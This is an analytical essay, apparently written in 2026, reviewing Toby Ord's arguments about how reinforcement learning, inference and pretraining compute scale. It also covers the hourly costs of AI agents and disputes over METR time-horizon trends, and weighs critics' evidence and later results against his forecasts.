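In the sequel, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (20 October 2025), Ord turns from theory to OpenAI's charts. In the RL panel of the o1 chart, 100 times the compute raises accuracy only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The RL line is about half as steep as the inference line, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concludes that going from 20 to 80 per cent, which took 100 times the inference compute, would take 10,000 times the RL compute.

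The 10,000 is a round number. A rise of 33 points over 100 times the compute is 16.5 points for each tenfold increase, so the requirement would be about 4,300 times. A later OpenAI chart, continuing from o1 to o3, shows accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over 10,000 times the RL compute. At that rate, the requirement would be about 7,400 times.

Ord also compares finished models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same scores. That fits his rule, since the square root of 10 is about 3. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third as many tokens as o3, but Ord only supposes that OpenAI had increased RL tenfold again, so this comparison doesn't independently support the rule.

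To compare RL with pretraining, Ord uses two earlier estimates, one from research on board games, that increasing inference compute 1,000 times improves performance about as much as increasing training compute 100 times. A hundredfold increase in pretraining compute is roughly one GPT generation. Matching that improvement would take three tenfold increases in inference compute, and therefore six in RL compute, for a total RL increase of 1,000,000 times.

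The 1,000,000 figure is much less certain than the 10,000. It combines a slope from one mathematics test with a conversion rate from older systems, and a small error in either changes the result by a large factor. If the RL line were twice as steep, the requirement would fall from 1,000,000 times to 1,000 times.

### Why the early gains were cheap

Even with such poor returns, RL could be worthwhile while it was a tiny part of training. If a developer uses *r* times as much compute on RL as on pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10*r*)/(1 + *r*).

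| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute after 10 times the RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

Ord illustrates the first row with o1 and o3, though OpenAI has not published the real shares. Raising the training cost by 9 per cent would have produced the same improvement as tripling the tokens in every answer, which is an excellent deal for a company with many users.

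The third row may describe xAI's Grok 4. A chart in its July 2025 launch video suggested that RL compute had caught up with pretraining compute. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He estimated that RL compute across the industry had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost of training by roughly a million. For xAI, that would mean replacing every chip in its data centre with five new data centres of the same size, and using five years of the world's electricity.

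In November, Ord revised the essay as *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* and softened his forecast slightly. In October he had expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from using ten times as much RL, but he now allowed for "another jump or two" from using 10 or 100 times as much. He also changed "may have lost" to "may be losing" in his claim about the field's ability to turn compute into intelligence effectively.

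### Does scarce information explain the shallow line?

Ord wrote that RL's poor scaling fits its poor supply of information. A commenter replied that a constant shortage can't make the line shallower. If RL always needs 10,000 times the compute for the same lesson, the score is

S = a + b × log₁₀(C/10,000) = (a − 4b) + b × log₁₀(C)

The line moves, but its slope is still *b*. The slope falls only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on. The commenter thought RL does become less efficient, partly because attempts grow longer, but by less than Ord estimated. On Ord's figures, matching an *x*-fold increase in pretraining takes *x*³ times the RL compute. The commenter guessed an exponent of 1.5 to 2, so matching a GPT generation would take 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute instead of 1,000,000 times.

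Ord accepted the mathematical point and agreed that longer attempts were part of the answer. In DeepSeek's training run for an early version of R1, the average attempt grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If the length of an attempt is proportional to the number of training steps so far, the compute for *N* steps is proportional to

1 + 2 + … + N ≈ N²/2

The number of steps therefore grows only as the square root of compute, and 100 times the compute pays for 10 times the steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, then

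S = a + b × log₁₀(√C) = a + (b/2) × log₁₀(C)

This halves the slope and accounts for a power of 2. The rest of Ord's power of 3 comes from the borrowed estimate that inference scaling is weaker than pretraining by a power of 1.5. Scarce information can explain a good part of the line's shallow slope, as long as attempts keep getting longer.

Developers have some control over that. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes an RL run with a penalty for long reasoning. The model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its reasoning again and improved further. However, Khatri and colleagues found that raising the limit on each attempt from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher final score.

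### Can better methods steepen it?

Epoch AI objected to how Ord measured his slopes. He had read them from a few points on a chart without numbers on its horizontal axes, and such slopes often depend on details that outsiders can't see. In his November revision, Ord partly answered this by reproducing a version of the chart that marks relative compute, which confirms the hundredfold range. Epoch AI gave more weight to a second objection, that better algorithms could change the slope. It pointed to Khatri and colleagues, whose best method produced a line more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm.

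Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) comparing RL methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on mathematics problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted an S-curve to the success rate:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

*R₀* is the starting success rate, *A* the ceiling, *C_mid* the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* the steepness. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half well. The best method had a ceiling of 0.61.

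More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of an earlier version of the method from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing one popular formula for updating the model with another raised the steepness, *B*, from 1.77 to 2.01, or 14 per cent. The doubling that Epoch AI cites therefore reflects a package of improvements, measured on much smaller runs than OpenAI's.

The paper supports the objection that the slope isn't fixed, but it also gives Ord a different reason for pessimism. With *B* at 2.01, going from a fifth to four-fifths of the total gain takes only about four times the compute, far less than anything on the o1 chart. The curve then flattens towards a ceiling of 0.61, so no amount of further training would get the model past 61 per cent. To do better, a developer has to raise the ceiling, for example by starting with a bigger pretrained model. In the same study, a larger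 model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute.

In results from 2026, RL kept improving models over longer training runs. Microsoft AI reports log-linear gains, which form a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis, over several thousand training steps. Meta reports the same, including on tasks the model had not seen in training. Although these gains continue for a long time, they follow the log-linear pattern Ord describes. Meta also plots its gains against steps, which would not show any extra compute used by longer attempts. Cheng and colleagues extended two of their runs to nearly twice the compute they had used to fit their curves. The model trained only on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming began to level off.

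Even if the line were twice as steep, RL would still need more compute than pretraining for the same gain. If the two started with equal shares of compute, scaling RL 1,000-fold would take about 500 times the original total, while the equivalent 100-fold increase in pretraining would take about 50 times.

### RL's share of training

Few figures have been published on RL's share of compute. Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75 per cent of pretraining compute for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the early version of R1. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing company Digital Applied, reports a much higher share at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. According to the article, Cursor disclosed that it had increased RL 20-fold for its model Composer 1.5 and used more compute on RL than had gone into pretraining the underlying model. A lopsided split is more workable for a specialised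 coding model than for a general one, so Cursor's case is weak evidence about the largest developers.

RL may also cost more than pretraining for the same amount of compute, because it spends much of its time generating text, which uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that RL achieves 5 to 20 per cent of a chip's peak speed, against 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, a calculation costs twice as much in RL as in pretraining. If the two started with equal compute, a tenfold increase in RL compute would then multiply the total training cost by 7 instead of 5.5.

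RL can still merit a sizable share of training despite its diminishing returns. On Ord's figures, a tenfold increase in RL is worth a third as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining. If the two gains add up, a developer does best by spending a third as much on RL as on pretraining, or a quarter of the total, however large the budget.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found a similar share by experiment. They pretrained small models on human chess games, used RL to train them on chess puzzles, and compared 36 combinations of the two. A formula fitted to the results put the best share for RL at about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million parameters and 28 per cent for one with 680 million, the best size at a larger budget. The agreement with Ord's figures may be a coincidence, since small chess models differ greatly from GPT-5.

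In these experiments, models that had pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. Ord's slopes come from a period when OpenAI kept using the same pretrained model. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, o1, o3 and GPT-5 were all built on GPT-4o. If the chess result holds at the scale of OpenAI's models, the company's return to pretraining in 2026 should have made its RL slope steeper too.

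## What the essays imply for AI progress, and the dispute over costs

In February 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, posted Ord's scaling essays as a series. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord explained what he thinks the essays imply together. He thinks "compute scaling", by which he means the strategy of adding chips to get more useful capabilities, is faltering for pretraining and will soon start to falter for RL and inference. His reason is that steady gains need exponentially growing inputs, which no developer can supply forever. He is neutral on whether the scaling laws themselves hold, but the strategy could fail even if they do.

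Ord expects the "tail-wind" that scaling has given AI progress since 2020 to halve. Compute would still affect how fast AI improves and which company leads, but it would no longer be the main factor. He doesn't say how much slower progress would be, but the growth rates he cited in *The Scaling Paradox* allow a rough estimate. Halving compute's contribution on a logarithmic scale would reduce its annual growth from fourfold to twofold, and the growth in effective compute from twelvefold to sixfold. Progress would then be about 28 per cent slower, and compute's share of it would drop from 56 to 39 per cent. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate, although researchers need compute to test them.

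Ben West, a co-author of METR's original paper on time horizons, asked whether the tail-wind would halve again with each generation of models. Ord replied that the effect was not a constant factor and was hard to describe in detail, since each kind of scaling has its own dynamics. He expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027. In 2026, developers could still increase RL about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that, and a lot of new computing capacity was due to arrive. He also allows that new kinds of scaling may replace the old ones, just as successive technologies kept Moore's law going.

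A shift towards inference would also affect governance. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expects people who can pay for more inference to get better AI than everyone else. Models whose weights anyone can download would matter somewhat less, because users would still have to pay to run them at length. Rules that depend on training compute, such as the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, could miss models that become powerful through inference. The first human-level systems might also cost more than the people they could replace. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord contrasted a system that costs $1 an hour with one that needs 10,000 times the inference and costs $10,000 an hour. The second might change little at first, which would give governments and safety researchers time to study it.

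### How much of the gain is longer reasoning?

These predictions matter most if recent progress came from inference. Ord tried to measure inference's share of that progress in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He needed a reasoning model and the base model it was trained from, so he used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and assumed that its base was the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5.

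For each of three benchmarks, Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's score against the number of tokens it generated, which gave a roughly straight line on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis. He used that line to estimate what Sonnet 3.7 would score if it generated only as many tokens as the older model. The gap between that estimate and the older model's actual score is the gain from RL at equal length. He attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

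| Benchmark | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer reasoning took up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH level 5 and more than 10 times as many on GPQA-Diamond. If Ord is wrong about the base model and Anthropic improved it before applying RL, then RL contributed even less at equal length than the table shows.

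Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier split the gains about evenly between RL and longer output. They credited RL with the difference between the older model and Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking switched off. But even with thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much as the older model, so part of the difference came from length. Ord's own figure of 92 per cent is probably too high, because scores on that test come too close to the top of the scale for a straight line to fit. He reports that RL's share is still much the smaller of the two when he uses an S-curve.

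The percentages show how much of the improvement a developer has to pay for again with every answer. They don't show that RL did little, since RL trained Sonnet 3.7 to make good use of 30 times as many tokens. They also cover only one step, from a model without extended reasoning to one with it. Ord considers the changes from one reasoning model to the next more important, but he couldn't isolate them because public models differ in many ways besides RL. The share probably varies widely between tests, as the effect of spending did when Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant.

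### What an hour of an agent's work costs

METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence that AI agents can do longer and longer tasks. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), asked whether developers were achieving this by spending ever more on each task. If so, METR's trend would be like Formula 1, showing what is possible but not what is practical. He defined an agent's hourly cost as

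hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50 per cent horizon ÷ length of that horizon

Because METR measures the horizon in human working time, an agent's hourly cost can be compared directly with a wage. If horizons and costs per task both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, the best agents become less competitive with people even as they become more capable.

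Ord couldn't answer the question from METR's total spending on each model, because METR often runs models far past the point where their performance levels off. He instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that plots time horizon against spending per task on logarithmic axes. Points with the same hourly cost lie on a line with a slope of 1. A model's hourly cost is lowest where its curve touches the cheapest of these lines, a point Ord calls its "sweet spot". He also marked a "saturation point", where 10 per cent more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1 per cent.

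At their sweet spots, the models cost between $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and $40 an hour, for o3, compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. The models cost far more near the top of their range, where Grok 4 reached $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 a task, and failed half the time.

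Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and saturation. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He inferred that METR's trend depended partly on unsustainable spending, and that practical use of agents would increasingly lag behind it.

Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's reasoning models looked so expensive. METR appeared to have estimated their prices from those of o1, and he thought the true costs might be several times lower. If the estimates were just three times too high, o3 would fall below the human price even at its full horizon. A later METR chart supports his suspicion, since it counts tokens instead of dollars and shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others. The first chart also covers few models, and some of its curves jump at the end because the models submitted their answers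 only at the last moment. In the February thread, Ord called his result "weak evidence of a noisy trend", having earlier called the evidence "moderate".

### Longer tasks or dearer work?

Spending per task can rise for two reasons, which Ryan Greenblatt separates in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. If *T* is the time a person would need, *w* the person's hourly wage and *r* the agent's cost as a fraction of the human cost, then

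cost per task = r × w × T

If an agent moves from one-hour to ten-hour tasks at a constant *r*, its cost as a fraction of human cost, each task costs ten times as much, but so does hiring a person to do it. Greenblatt reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from raising *r*, since only these bring AI closer to being uneconomic. He suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models that could do longer tasks at the same *r*, though he allows for exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts illustrate the idea with invented data and are not evidence for it.

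Ord's hourly cost is simply *r* × *w*, so the two men agree on what to measure. They disagree about whether it has risen.

A more detailed analysis, published in 2026 on Redwood Research's blog and the forum LessWrong, tests Greenblatt's idea on METR's public data. It compares the cost of each run, estimated from token count and listed prices, with the human cost of the same task. For tasks close to each model's 50 per cent horizon, the median successful run by a recent model cost about 3 per cent as much as a person, with no upward trend from model to model. Relative to human cost, successful runs on longer tasks were no more expensive than those on shorter ones.

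The author then asked how long a task each model could do within a budget. The "affordable horizon" is the longest task for which

P(success) × P(cost within the cap, given success) ≥ 0.5

These horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was uncapped or capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of human cost. At Ord's wage of $120 an hour, the tightest cap is $3.75 an hour. If high spending had driven the trend, a tight cap should have slowed it, but it barely did.

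According to the analysis, Ord's method overstates hourly costs 9- to 64-fold. METR finds a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its results on tasks of many lengths, and successes on very long tasks raise the whole curve. The model therefore reaches its full horizon on METR's chart only if the budget for each task is big enough to pay for those long successes. Ord divides that budget by the horizon, which is shorter than the tasks that require so large a budget. For GPT-5, the author says, this amounts to dividing the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours. GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

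The objection is sound, but the mismatch in length explains only part of the discrepancy. Dividing the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours overstates the hourly cost by a factor of 2.5. Most of the rest must come from the difference between a budget large enough for expensive runs and the cost of a typical successful run. A company that must decide in advance how much to let an agent spend may care about the budget as well as the typical cost.

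The 3 per cent figure is also biased because it leaves out failures, and models may succeed mostly on cheap tasks. Counting failed runs raised the median for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are also expensive, but it changed the median little for most other models and produced no upward trend. Costs also stayed well below the human level at the 80 per cent horizon, where this bias matters less. Differences in the software around the models could distort comparisons too, though the author thinks they would have to change costs manyfold to hide a trend.

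The analysis does give Ord some support on how long the horizons are. With spending capped at about $10 a task, GPT-5's horizon was around two hours. Expensive successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours raised the headline figure to about three and a half hours, an increase of some three-quarters. Heavy spending would speed up the trend only if this increase grew from one model to the next.

Ord commented on a draft of the analysis. In an earlier forum discussion of his essay, Ord had said that a subset of METR's data was enough to raise the question but not really to answer it. On present evidence, the critics have the stronger case about the trend because they used more models, data from individual runs and better price data.

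Cheap runs don't guarantee cheap work, however. If someone must check each attempt, and *v* is the cost of checking as a fraction of the human cost of the task, the expected cost of one success is

(r + v)/p

where *p* is the chance of success. With *r* at 3 per cent, *p* at one half and free checking, a success costs 6 per cent of the human price. If checking takes a fifth of the time that the task would take a person, it costs 46 per cent. In the same forum discussion, Ord suggested that human verification might turn out to be the real limit.

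Reliability also matters. In another 2025 essay, Ord modelled agents as having the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. On that model, an agent that succeeds half the time on 70-minute tasks would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about one minute. He has since accepted a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who found that the chance of failing falls as a task goes on, so these extrapolations are uncertain.

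METR has since proposed measures that take spending into account. In a July note on capability metrics, METR (2026) describes the "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person given the same money. METR draws agents' performance curves as flattening sooner than people's, and suggests that this is accurate for most tasks today. Agents then do better at small budgets and people at large ones, much as in the chart Ord used.

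### Does value keep pace with cost?

Ben West also raised the possibility, in the February thread, that rising costs don't matter if the value of the work rises as fast. He pointed to two OpenAI graphs showing that the company's compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. OpenAI described a cycle in which compute improves models, better models bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. If AI work were valued at a fixed human wage, a task twice as long would be worth exactly twice as much, which wouldn't justify more than twice the cost. West thought this simplification was implausible.

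Ord accepted the numbers but doubted that the growth in compute explained the growth in revenue. If revenue varies as a power of compute, and both triple together, the power is 1, so revenue is proportional to compute. He found it hard to believe that something as messy as revenue, which depends on competition, customers and prices, would follow such a simple law, or that the law would still hold after the move from pretraining to RL and inference. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford, or that the company set its prices to match the growth in investment. He doubted that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue. He also noted that it was unclear which compute the graph included.

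Ord's weaker argument is the contrast between the power of 1 and the 0.05 in the scaling law for loss. *The Scaling Paradox* itself allows that value may rise much faster than technical metrics improve, so a low exponent for loss doesn't rule out a high one for revenue. His point about causation is stronger, because a few years of parallel growth can't show which quantity drives the other.

Even if Ord is right about the cause, OpenAI's revenue and compute were both tripling each year, which is some evidence that the growth in compute was affordable. It doesn't show that each task was worth its cost, since revenue also rises when more people use AI, and investors paid for part of the compute.

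### The forecast so far

The time horizons METR measures have grown faster since Ord began the series. In its January update, METR (2026) put the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 at about seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year, while the cost-ratio analysis gave about three months for more recent models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the longest measured horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12 with Claude Opus 4.6, though the second figure's 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

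The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

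METR's horizons have not shown the slight slowdown that Ord expected in 2026. He made an exception for them in February, saying they might keep rising partly through higher spending, because a test that ignores cost would not capture his main worry. The exception is reasonable, but it makes the horizons a poor test of his forecast. The cost-ratio analysis is a better test, and it found almost the same rapid growth under tight caps, though it covers only models released by early 2026.

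In February Ord also repeated his warning that RL has made benchmarks a weaker guide to general progress. Data on OpenAI's and Google's own use of AI is consistent with this. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares that data with extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing. Practical use does lag, as Ord predicted, but Naam attributes the lag to the messiness of real work, while Ord attributed it to cost in his essay on agents.

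Other evidence from 2026 counts against even a slight slowdown. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster than before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own work on research probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent more. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

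Ord's main forecast concerns 2027 and later, so none of these results settles it. He expected researchers to matter more as scaling weakened, but his forecast did not include a large supply of AI systems doing research. These systems run on inference compute, so if they keep producing better algorithms, adding chips could speed up progress in a way that his three essays do not measure.
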